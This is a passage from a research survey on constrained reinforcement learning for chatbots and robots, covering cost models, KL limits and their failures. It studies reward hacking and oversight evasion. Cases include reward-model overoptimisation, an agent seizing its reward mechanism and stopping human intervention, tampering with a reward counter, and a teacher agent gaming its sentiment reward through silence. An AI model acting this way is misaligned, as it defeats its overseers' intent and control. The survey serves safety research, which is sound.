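In the original experiments, Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, through three rounds of this training. The share of harmful replies to their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%. Those prompts were meant to provoke harmful replies, and the chatbot is tiny by today's standards, so the figures say little about current systems. Safe RLHF remains the usual baseline. When Li and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters, an AI judge preferred its replies to those of the starting model as follows:

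| Training | More helpful | More harmless | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |

Training on reward alone left the average cost below zero, so a limit of zero wouldn't have been binding. The reported results don't show why Safe RLHF lowered the cost so much further. It also improved helpfulness, which would be unexpected if greater safety always reduced reward. Li and colleagues think safety and helpfulness tend to go together in chatbot replies, unlike speed and collision avoidance in robots.

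### How very safe replies offset unsafe ones

Ideally, no reply to any prompt would have a positive cost. Du and colleagues note that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, and that much of the research, including Safe RLHF, limits the average cost instead. Consider two policies that each answer four prompts:

| Prompt | Cost under policy A | Cost under policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | −5 | −1 |
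| Holiday itinerary | −4 | −1 |
| Dose of a common painkiller | −3 | 1 |
| Instructions for making poison | 10 | 2 |
| **Average** | **−0.5** | **0.25** |

Policy A meets a limit of zero even though it gives out the poison instructions, while Policy B fails with two mild violations. Policy A could also get further below the limit by making the bread recipe even safer, perhaps by adding unnecessary warnings.

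Markov's inequality doesn't apply here, because it requires costs that are never negative. If scores can go as low as −10, a policy's replies can score +1 on 90% of prompts and −10 on the rest, and still average −0.1.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the problem safety compensation. In its experiments with Safe RLHF, about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training. It proposes replacing each cost with its positive part, max(c, 0), before averaging. Policy A's average is then 2.5 and policy B's is 0.75, so the ranking is reversed. Positive parts can't offset each other, so their average is zero only if every reply has a cost of zero or less. With this change, only a few replies per batch were unsafe at the end of training.

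The rectified cost brings back the training difficulties of a zero threshold. A designer could avoid them by allowing a small positive average. If the average positive part of the cost is limited to 0.05, then at most 5% of replies can have a cost of 1 or more, by Markov's inequality.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) introduces HC-RLHF, one of two later methods that change the guarantee. HC-RLHF adds a Seldonian test on held-out data and returns a chatbot only if it passes. According to the paper, this also produced more helpful and more harmless replies than Safe RLHF. The test addresses sampling error, which is separate from compensation. If the test measures average cost, policy A could pass it with high confidence.

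RAD, from 2026, does address the shape of the cost distribution. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a dominance constraint, which RAD enforces with optimal transport, a way of matching one distribution to another. In the usual first-order sense, dominance means that for every cost level t, the new policy exceeds t no more often than a comparison policy does. Extra-safe bread recipes therefore can't offset poison instructions, because the share of replies with a cost above 9 has its own limit. But the guarantee is relative, so if the comparison policy gives out poison instructions in 2% of replies, the new policy may do so too.

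### Penalising only the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, change both the cost model and the way training enforces the limit. They drop the adjustable multiplier and maximise

J_R(π) − λ·max( 0, J_C(π) − d )

with a fixed λ. This looks like the penalty weight that failed the two-route delivery robot, but it applies only to cost above the threshold, and that makes a large difference. With d = 0.1, a robot that takes the short route on a share p of trips scores 6 + 4p while p is at most 0.1. Beyond that, each extra unit of p adds 4 in reward and loses λ in penalty. For any λ above 4, the best choice is therefore p = 0.1, the mixture that no ordinary penalty weight could single out. If λ is below 4, the robot takes the short route every time.

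A fixed λ thus has to exceed the Lagrange multiplier, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under their objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. The best feasible policy incurs no penalty, so the penalised policy must earn at least as much after its penalty is subtracted. That penalty, λ times the excess over the limit, therefore can't be more than the extra reward the penalised policy earns over the feasible one. But with rewards of either sign, the extra reward could be as much as 2R_max, so the theorem as stated seems to need twice the λ. For rewards within ±10 and ε = 0.01, λ would have to be at least 2,000. In practice they use a moderate value without calculating R_max, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the chatbots they trained stay within ε of the limit.

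Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also applies to average cost, and say that a limit on every reply would make training brittle. Their cost model still reduces the compensation problem, because it is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, and its score is a probability between 0 and 1. The safest possible bread recipe scores 0, so it can't have a negative score that cancels out a poison recipe's positive one. If the average score is 0.1, at most 20% of replies can score 0.5 or more.

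Their reason for abandoning comparisons is less convincing. With k replies to a prompt there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, and they argue that the comparisons can push a safe reply's score above zero just because the other replies are safer. Suppose five safe replies all start with a score of zero. The worst loses four comparisons, each of which pushes its score up with a force of ½, while its label pushes down with a force of ½, so its score rises at first. But scores of −5, −10, −15, −20 and −25 would satisfy all ten comparisons and all five labels, so the two kinds of data don't conflict. Such an error must come from something else, such as stopping training early or limiting how large the scores can get.

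Pandit and colleagues found such an error when they gave Safe RLHF's cost model a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. The cost model scored the reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while their own classifier scored it 0.05. They suspect that the cost model reacts to words such as "lock picking" rather than to what a reply says. Their classifier agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. People preferred their chatbot's replies to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, including on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. They changed both the cost model and the penalty, so this result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

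The labels also reflect a policy choice. They mark a reply as unsafe if it contains information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's apparent intention. Changing the threshold therefore can't make the model answer a chemistry teacher but refuse a poisoner who asks the same question.

### Setting the multiplier after training

Changing a limit normally means training the chatbot again. Chittepu and colleagues avoid this with LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), which leaves the chatbot alone and chooses among its replies. It uses the fact that, for a given λ, the policy that maximises Safe RLHF's Lagrangian has a simple form:

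π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp( (r(x,y) − λc(x,y)) / β ).

Suppose the chatbot gives two replies equally often. Reply A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and reply B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With β = 1 and no penalty, the formula gives A a probability of 73%, and the average cost is 0.46. With λ = 0.5, the two replies have the same net score, so each has a probability of 50% and the average cost is zero. With λ = 1, the probability of A falls to 27%.

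The average cost falls smoothly as λ rises, whereas the delivery robot jumped from one route to the other at λ = 4. The change is smooth because the KL term penalises moving all the probability to one reply, which would take the policy further from the reference. λ alone therefore specifies the constrained policy, and it is easy to find. Chittepu and colleagues sample replies to a small set of prompts, estimate the average cost at a trial value of λ, and keep halving the search range until the cost meets the limit.

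The chatbot then writes several replies to each real prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. This method, called best-of-N sampling, only approximates the formula. In the two-reply example with N = 4, it returns A in 15 cases out of 16 if λ is just below 0.5, but in only one case out of 16 if λ is just above 0.5, so the average cost drops from 0.875 to −0.875. The change is smoother in real chatbots because they have many possible replies. With both of the three-billion-parameter models that Chittepu and colleagues tested, smaller values of λ led to violations of the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

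They then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts. For the model built on Llama, the calibrated λ was 0.6. Separate reward and cost models scored the replies as very harmful at λ = 0, and as less helpful but little safer at λ = 2. Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off of all the methods, so LARA's advantage is that it needs fewer resources and is more flexible, rather than that it gives better results.

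GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, rated the best-of-N replies about the same at all three values of λ. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores, and conclude that it merges the two into one impression of quality. They may be right, but the same result would appear if λ mostly changed features that affect only the scores of learned cost models. Human ratings would help to decide between the two explanations.

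### When the ranking is right and the average is wrong

Safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point, but they don't measure how bad an unsafe episode is. Li and colleagues argue that this makes ordinary Bradley–Terry cost models dangerous for robots. Accidents tend to come in runs, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is often poorly placed to avoid the next, so a few episodes have enormous costs.

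Suppose the limit is an average of 20 unsafe steps, and four episodes have the costs below. The middle column gives the true cost relative to the limit:

| Unsafe steps | True cost minus 20 | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −15 | −15 |
| 10 | −10 | −10 |
| 15 | −5 | −5 |
| 200 | 180 | 10 |
| **Average** | **37.5** | **−5** |

The learned costs rank every pair and classify every episode correctly, but their average is below zero, so training would treat an unsafe policy as feasible. More comparisons wouldn't fix this, because the model already predicts with a probability above 99.99% that annotators will prefer the third episode to the fourth, and raising the fourth episode's score from 10 to 180 would barely change the loss.

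Li and colleagues' remedy, Preference-based Constrained RL (PbCRL), adds a dead zone of width δ above the boundary. For unsafe episodes, the label term becomes −log σ(c − δ), so training pushes their costs above δ, not just above zero. At a cost of 1 with δ = 1, the upward push is 0.5, compared with 0.27 without the dead zone.

Their theory shows that this makes high learned costs more common at every positive level, but not that it recovers the heavy tail, as they claim. Moving the unsafe half of a bell curve a fixed distance to the right would also make high costs more common, but the tail would still fall off as fast as before. The proof also assumes that each episode's cost can be set independently, although in practice one network produces them all. The dead zone does correct in the right direction, but whether the correction is the right size has to be judged from the experiments.

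PbCRL also adds a term to the loss that rewards the cost model for giving varied scores, since a nearly flat cost gives the policy little to learn from. Labelling happens in two rounds. The cost model trains first on 18,000 queries about recorded episodes, then on 2,000 about episodes from the policy being trained. During the second round, PbCRL adjusts δ until the model's predicted violation rate matches the rate in the labels.

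The tests covered six simulated robot tasks. Each cell gives the true average cost, then the reward:

| Task (limit) | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (5) | 4.8, 2,619 | 4.7, 2,367 | 5.6, 2,494 | 3.3, 2,084 |
| Walker (5) | 4.9, 3,057 | 4.6, 2,659 | 4.9, 2,807 | 3.7, 2,415 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5.0, 5,876 | 4.9, 5,247 | 5.9, 5,948 | 4.1, 4,816 |
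| Goal (20) | 20.7, 23.5 | 18.5, 23.4 | 27.0, 24.3 | 8.2, 5.8 |
| Push (35) | 36.2, 4.8 | 34.9, 3.2 | 41.9, 4.1 | 20.1, 1.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3, 9.0 | 37.5, 8.7 | 50.8, 9.0 | 4.3, −2.0 |

RLSF, an earlier method that learns whether each step is safe, overestimated costs here, and its robots were so cautious that they did little. The plain Bradley–Terry model exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, by as much as 35%, although its own learned cost was close to zero on the three navigation tasks. PbCRL stayed within the limit on all six. On Button, the plain model was slightly better at telling safe episodes from unsafe ones (82% against 80%), yet its policy exceeded the limit by 10.8. A cost model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a threshold on its scores will work.

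On Goal, the true cost fell as the dead zone widened, from 28.1 with no dead zone to 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. Li and colleagues also tried reducing the cost by lowering the plain model's threshold, but this gave a worse trade-off between reward and safety. They add that nobody would know how far to lower it when the true limit exists only in people's labels. The same objection applies to the starting value of δ, which they could check against the true cost because they were working in a simulator. The second round of labelling helps with this. Without it, the cost on Goal was 22.7, which is over the limit.

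A program rather than a person labelled the robot episodes, using the true costs and limits, and the recorded episodes came from an agent that had trained with the true cost. Real annotators make mistakes. With 10% of the labels wrong, PbCRL's learned costs on Goal were still closer to the true distribution than the plain model's, but with 30% wrong they were slightly further away. In a driving task where costs vary less, the two models were about equally close even with perfect labels, as one would expect if the heavy tail causes the problem.

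### One limit for every task

The limits in the table differ because Li and colleagues matched them to each task's difficulty. They also tried a limit of 20 on all six tasks, but report that returns on Push and Button then fell nearly to zero for every method, which made the methods impossible to tell apart.

The agent that knew the true cost earned 1.8 on Push and 2.6 on Button, or 38% and 29% of what it had earned under the looser limits, so "nearly zero" is an overstatement. The methods also differed clearly in cost. PbCRL finished at 20.7 on Push and 19.1 on Button, while the plain Bradley–Terry policies finished at 28.2 and 25.7.

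On the three running tasks, the limit of 20 was four times the original. The agent that knew the true cost came close to the new limit or slightly exceeded it on each task, and its reward rose by 7% for the half-cheetah, 6% for the humanoid and less than 1% for the walker. Choosing 20 for every robot because it sounded reasonable would have roughly quadrupled the walker's violations with almost no gain in reward.

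A learned cost makes this kind of mistake harder to see and correct, because the limit of 20 appears only in the labels that sorted episodes into safe and unsafe, not in the trained model. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no cost model. It uses the threshold to sort recorded episodes into preferred and dispreferred ones, then adjusts an existing policy to favour the preferred behaviour. The paper reports 60% to 92% fewer violations and catastrophic failures, at a small fraction of the computing time of other methods. But the trained policy gives no score to compare with a limit, and anyone who wants a different limit has to sort the episodes and adjust the policy again.

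### Reusing a learned constraint

Building a cost model takes a lot of human effort, so it matters whether the model remains useful when the task changes. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, studied this in a driving simulator. The reward was for something easy to specify, such as keeping to a target speed. The constraint represented driving preferences, such as usually staying in a lane and not getting too close to other cars.

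They compared two ways of using the same preferences, as a constraint and as a penalty subtracted from the reward. Both worked in the original scenario once they had tuned the penalty. They then changed the scenario in two ways:

- When the goal was to pull over at the side of the road, the penalty was too strong and the car never completed the task. The constrained car pulled over safely.
- When three vehicles blocked the road, the penalty was too weak and the car tried to drive through them to keep its speed. The constrained car stopped.

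Each scenario needed a different penalty weight. In all three, even the smallest weight that kept the car within the limit gave a lower reward than the constraint did. The comparison used the simulator's true constraint function, so these results assume the preferences are already known. A learned constraint function transfers only if it is also accurate in the new scenario, and a cost model trained without examples of blocked roads may not be.

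Lindner and colleagues also looked at how many questions it takes to learn the constraint. Their algorithm picks driving controllers from a fixed list and collects noisy yes-or-no answers about whether each one is acceptable. The true constraint value is the probability of one of the two answers, which avoids the arbitrary zero because a limit on a probability means the same thing for every controller. The algorithm skips questions about controllers that are clearly acceptable, clearly unacceptable or worse than an acceptable one it has already found.

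The number of questions needed for a controller grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold, so a controller half as far away needs four times as many. To guarantee finding the best acceptable controller 95% of the time, the algorithm needed about 100,000 answers, which is unrealistic for human judges. With narrower confidence intervals that carry no guarantee, it still found the right controller in tests using about 1,000 answers, which is realistic.

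### Limits on learned rewards

Learned reward models can also need thresholds. A policy trained hard enough on a reward model eventually produces replies that score well without being good, and beyond that point a higher score goes with lower quality. Moskovitz and colleagues set the threshold at that point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023).

Suppose a reward model scores how detailed a summary is, and true quality is q = s − s²/12 for a score of s. Quality peaks at 3 when s = 6 and falls back to zero at s = 12. An unconstrained policy would keep raising the score past 6. If training instead aims for a score of 6, the reward model stops influencing the policy once the score reaches 6.

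Chatbot developers often add up the scores from several reward models, and Moskovitz and colleagues give each model its own threshold and Lagrange multiplier. The multipliers act as weights that change during training to keep each score within the range where it still tracks quality. The turning points depend on one another when the scores are correlated. If a second model also gives long summaries higher scores, raising its score makes summaries longer, and the best score for detail may no longer be 6. Finding each threshold separately can therefore give the wrong combination. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a method that searches for the turning points within a single training run.

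Finding a turning point requires a measure of true quality that is more trustworthy than the reward models. Researchers can use a better metric that they have kept out of training, but a company with a new product may have only human ratings, which are slow to collect. The company can still collect ratings for a few hundred replies at several stages of training, far fewer than it would need to train on human ratings alone. The threshold it finds applies to that policy and those reward models, so it would have to repeat the measurements after retraining either.

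## Can a policy meet its constraints and still be unsafe?

A policy can stay within every limit and still cause harm that none of the limits covers. Whether such a policy counts as safe depends on the definition of safety, and some researchers come close to defining it as meeting the constraints.

### The case for constraint satisfaction

In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained RL as the standard framework for safe exploration, which means keeping an agent from doing harm while it learns by trial and error. They based their argument on how engineers make a system safer, which is to identify hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and keep the system away from them. Constraints keep a policy away from hazards in the same way.

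The framework also separates safety from performance. Ray and colleagues object to judging safety by the reward alone, for example by requiring it to improve steadily or vary little, because this conflates how safely an agent acts with how well it does its task. One of their rules for comparing agents ranks every agent that satisfies the constraints above every agent that violates them. If the cost limit is 25, a robot that reaches one target at an average cost of 24 ranks above a robot that reaches a hundred at an average cost of 26.

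Constraints also make safety measurable. OpenAI described quantifying safe exploration as the first step towards progress on it. Once researchers agree on a cost function and a threshold, they can test the same policy separately and compare results. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, after which reducing the cost doesn't make the system meaningfully safer, and a threshold can mark that point. In 2024, Wachi and colleagues called the constrained approach prevalent in safe RL.

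Ray and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to constrained RL, which is that somebody still has to write the cost functions, and a mistake there can produce an unsafe agent. Constrained RL might therefore just move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the constraints. They reply that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s may make constraints easier to learn from human data. This is a reasonable way to seek better constraints, but learned cost models have errors of their own, and meeting a constraint doesn't prevent harms it doesn't cover.

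In the easier version of their benchmark's Goal task, a robot has to avoid hazards on its way to a target. The scene also contains a vase, but the robot isn't penalized for hitting it. A robot that hits the vase in every episode and never enters a hazard therefore has a cost of zero. The researchers left the vase out of the cost on purpose, but a designer who forgot to include it could get the same behavior, also with zero cost.

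### Harm to what nobody measured

Leaving something out of an agent's objective, such as a vase, can lead to worse than occasional accidental damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain why in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. The person would like more of every attribute, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

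Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. The numbers below assume that no attribute can fall below zero:

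| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| End, if diversity must be at least 5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5 | 0 | 12.2 | 17.2 |

Optimisation helps at first because revenue and engagement quality start out low. After the halfway point, the objective keeps rising while the true value falls, and the system ends up worse than it began. A designer who checked only the early results would miss this decline.

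Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study incomplete objectives rather than cost limits, but the last row adds a constraint on diversity to their example. The constraint raises the final true value from 14.1 to 17.2, but well-being still falls to zero even though the policy meets the constraint exactly. A second constraint, keeping well-being at 5 or above, would raise the true value to 20, but the designers left well-being out because they couldn't measure it.

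The floor of zero keeps the loss small in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough and if, loosely, changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The result holds for any optimisation method that eventually maximises the objective. A weak optimiser may stop partway and do some good, so constraints that are adequate for one agent may not be adequate for a more capable one.

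They suggest two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. But this means limiting the agent's effects on a long and partly unknown list of things, which they expect to remain difficult. The second is for people to revise the objective as the world changes, so that it always includes the attributes where an extra unit of resources is currently worth most to them. At the start of the example, an extra unit is worth seven times as much when put into revenue as when put into diversity. Once all four attributes reach 5, it is worth the same in either, and the agent should stop. This remedy assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective. It also requires someone to notice that well-being is falling.

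### Trusting an imitation

Designers rarely have a trusted person's policy, so when they limit an agent's distance from it, they measure distance from a model trained to imitate recordings of what the person did. The limit seems to remove the need for a complete list of constraints, because a careful person avoids the vase without being asked and an agent that acts much like that person should too. But that reasoning applies to the person's policy rather than to the model.

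Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that a policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitation of a person but an infinite divergence from the person. Suppose a trusted driver never mounts the pavement, but an imitation of the driver does so with probability 1%. The imitation is good by the usual standard because the KL divergence of the driver from the imitation is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a divergence of 0 nats from it, but its divergence from the driver is infinite because it sometimes mounts the pavement and the driver never does.

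Imitation training causes this asymmetry. It makes the person's recorded actions more probable under the model, which reduces the divergence of the person from the model. Giving a little probability to actions the person would never take barely increases that divergence. An agent under a KL limit can then amplify that probability. By the earlier calculation for rare events, a limit of 0.1 nats lets the agent raise the chance of mounting the pavement from 1% to about 8%.

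### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator to see whether better imitation would solve the problem. It considers every computer program that could predict the person's actions and gives each a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler explanations start with more weight. After each action, programs that assigned it a high probability gain weight and the others lose weight. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian reasoning that no real computer can carry out exactly.

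Their main theorem concerns what happens after an unprecedented event, such as the first time that the agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House. It shows that an agent can then pursue nearly the highest possible reward while staying fairly close to the imitator. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program the imitator is considering and write a twin of it. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens. After that, it predicts that the person will pursue nearly the highest possible reward.
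2. The twin needs some extra code, Δ bits long, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data about the person can favour one over the other.
4. Every program has a twin of this kind, so when the event first happens, the twins hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a real reward-seeker would give it.
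5. An agent that switches to seeking reward at that moment is at most Δ ln 2 nats from the imitator, however long it continues.

The extra code has to describe the event, the reward function and a target that tells the program when it has found a good enough policy. Rounding the target makes it shorter, at the price of slightly less reward. The code also needs a fixed part for searching through plans, which is the same length whatever the event. (As printed, the theorem divides by log 2 where its proof supports multiplying by it. This makes the printed bound looser but not false.)

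The person's good behaviour gives no protection, because the twins match all of it. More data gives very little protection. As the recordings get longer, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The event can be as simple as the clock reaching a particular round number. An agent can imitate the person until then without using any of its KL budget, then use all of it afterwards. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

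The theorem shows that a policy can earn a high reward within a modest KL budget. The danger depends on a further assumption, that only unsafe behaviour earns nearly the highest reward. For example, an agent in the real world might get the most reward by seizing control of the mechanism that delivers it and stopping people from intervening. If nothing else earns as much, and the agent is clever enough to find this strategy, the best policy within the budget is unsafe. Cohen and colleagues cite the result on missing attributes as one reason to expect extreme rewards to come with bad outcomes.

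How worrying this is depends on the length of the extra code. If it takes 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, the switch uses at most 693 nats. A limit of 0.1 nats over the agent's whole lifetime, measured against the ideal imitator, would still allow the switch, but only in about one lifetime in 7,000. An average limit of 0.1 nats per step would allow the full switch if the agent ran for about 7,000 steps. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against per-step limits than against a small limit on the total.

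### Why total variation distance is worse

Cohen and colleagues proved that a limit on total variation distance fails even if the designer has the trusted person's exact policy. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. The researchers don't conclude that designers should replace KL divergence with another measure.

Suppose a person chooses a careful plan 90% of the time and a faster plan 10% of the time, and never tampers with the reward counter. The careful plan earns 5, the faster one earns 6 and tampering earns 100. If the total variation distance between the agent's policy and the person's can be at most 0.05, the agent maximizes its expected reward by tampering 5% of the time, choosing the careful plan 85% of the time and leaving the faster plan at 10%. Shifting that 5% to the faster plan would also have raised the reward,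 but by less.

Shifting a given amount of probability uses the same amount of the allowance, whichever action receives it. If an agent made a second-best action more likely, it could instead give that extra probability to the best action, which would raise the reward without increasing the distance.

With a KL limit, the agent in the example could never tamper, because the person never does. A limit of 0.1 nats would let it choose the faster plan up to 26% of the time. But the limit rules out tampering only if the person's policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, and an imitation of that policy usually doesn't.

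### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of their argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. After each reply, a second model scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, including the student's words, and the teacher's total KL budget for it was either 10 or 20 nats.

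They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, as chatbot developers commonly do. A low penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty high enough to prevent this kept the agent from ever learning much. They therefore built the limit into the network. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the network's own distribution with Mixtral's to match that amount.

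The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Because empty replies are short, many more of them fit into a conversation. For example, a conversation with room for six ordinary exchanges of 40 tokens, each with a reward of 0.9, would have a total reward of 5.4. The same conversation would have room for 32 silent exchanges of 8 tokens, for a total of 16.

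With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher could settle on silence early in the conversation, and continuing it then used few nats. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A limit of 10 nats was too low for it to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but it used nearly all 10 on moving towards silence and had moderate success.

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, the average divergence per token halved. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

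They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older chatbot model, to compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised teacher in each pair:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

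The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points. No people rated the conversations, but the preference is strong, and few students would want a teacher who ignores them.

It is less clear that imperfect imitation was the cause. A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that its reference does in only one of 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers responded to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence less often than that, so the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned from. They may well be right, but they couldn't measure this. If silence were slightly more common than they suppose, the same result could occur with a perfect imitation. The experiment does show that a limit of 10 nats can permit behaviour nobody wanted, even when the limit is built into the network so that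 the policy can't exceed it during training.

The result was bad but not catastrophic, and it leaves one step of the theory untested. In the theorem, reward-seeking is simple because a short program can describe it, whereas silence is simple for a different reason and happened to earn a high reward here.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the recordings, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

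Suppose three models of the driver remain plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Swerve within the lane | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Mount the pavement | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

If the three models had equal weight, an ordinary Bayesian imitator would mount the pavement with probability 3.3%, and an agent could amplify that probability. The cautious imitator gives mounting the pavement zero probability, because the driver never does it under two plausible models.

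The guarantee follows from the definition of KL divergence. If the set contains the correct model of the person, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Lowering the reference probabilities can only increase an agent's divergence from them, so any agent within b nats of the cautious imitator is also within b nats of the person.

The agent must also be allowed to ask for help. In the example, the closest policy that always acts brakes 75% of the time and swerves 25%. That policy is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 nats from the cautious imitator, so with a limit of 0.1 nats, no policy that always acts would be feasible.

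The number of questions could be a serious problem. The earlier work proved that the cube of the probability of asking for help, summed over all steps, is finite. The probability must therefore fall over time, but it could fall slowly. If it were t^−0.34 at step t, the guarantee would hold, but after a million steps the agent would have asked about 14,000 questions and would still be asking for help on nearly 1% of steps.

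The set must also be very inclusive to keep the correct model in it. In the theory, the imitator removes a model only if its weight is below a share α of the combined weight of the models ranked at or above it. Keeping the correct model with 95% probability requires α to be below 5% of that model's starting weight. If describing the person takes 1,000 bits, that starting weight is 2^−1000. A wrong model of similar length could then stay in the set until it had predicted the data about 1,000 bits worse than the models ranked above it. Until then, the imitator would ask for help wherever that model disagreed with the others.

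Nobody can yet run this imitator, which Cohen and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their work. They suggest that training several ordinary models and comparing them might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves. Their negative results are limited too, because the theorem concerns an unrealistic algorithm and the models in the experiment were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They argue that if a problem affects a perfectly careful reasoner, developers should watch for it as real systems become more careful. That is a good reason for concern, but real networks don't weigh every program by its length, so the theorem doesn't establish how much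 probability they give to behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

### When a greater distance is safer

In this work, the reference is a person the designer trusts, or an imitation of one. Developers training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests often measure its distance from its version before that training, which may be an unsafe reference. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* that moving further from such a reference can help.

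Fine-tuning a chatbot (training it further for another purpose) can weaken its refusals, even when the training is ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems. FRPO (Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization) is meant to find a policy that would still score well after later training. During safety training, it maximises the lowest average reward of any policy within a given KL divergence of the current one.

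Suppose one chatbot scores 0.9 on every reply, and another scores 1 on 95% of replies and 0 on the other 5%, for an average of 0.95. Ordinary training favors the second chatbot. But a later change with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats could raise its share of zero-scoring replies to about 17% and lower its average to 0.83. The same change would leave the first chatbot at 0.9, because a finite KL divergence can only alter how often a chatbot gives replies it could already give, and all of the first chatbot's replies score 0.9. FRPO therefore favors the first chatbot.

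Sabbaghi and colleagues varied how far safety training could move the model from its starting point. The models that moved further scored higher on safety after later fine-tuning. They attribute this to a tight limit leaving too little room to find a robust policy. They show the result in a graph without exact figures. They tested only FRPO, and only at distances that didn't reduce helpfulness or make the replies much less varied, so the result doesn't support removing the limit altogether.

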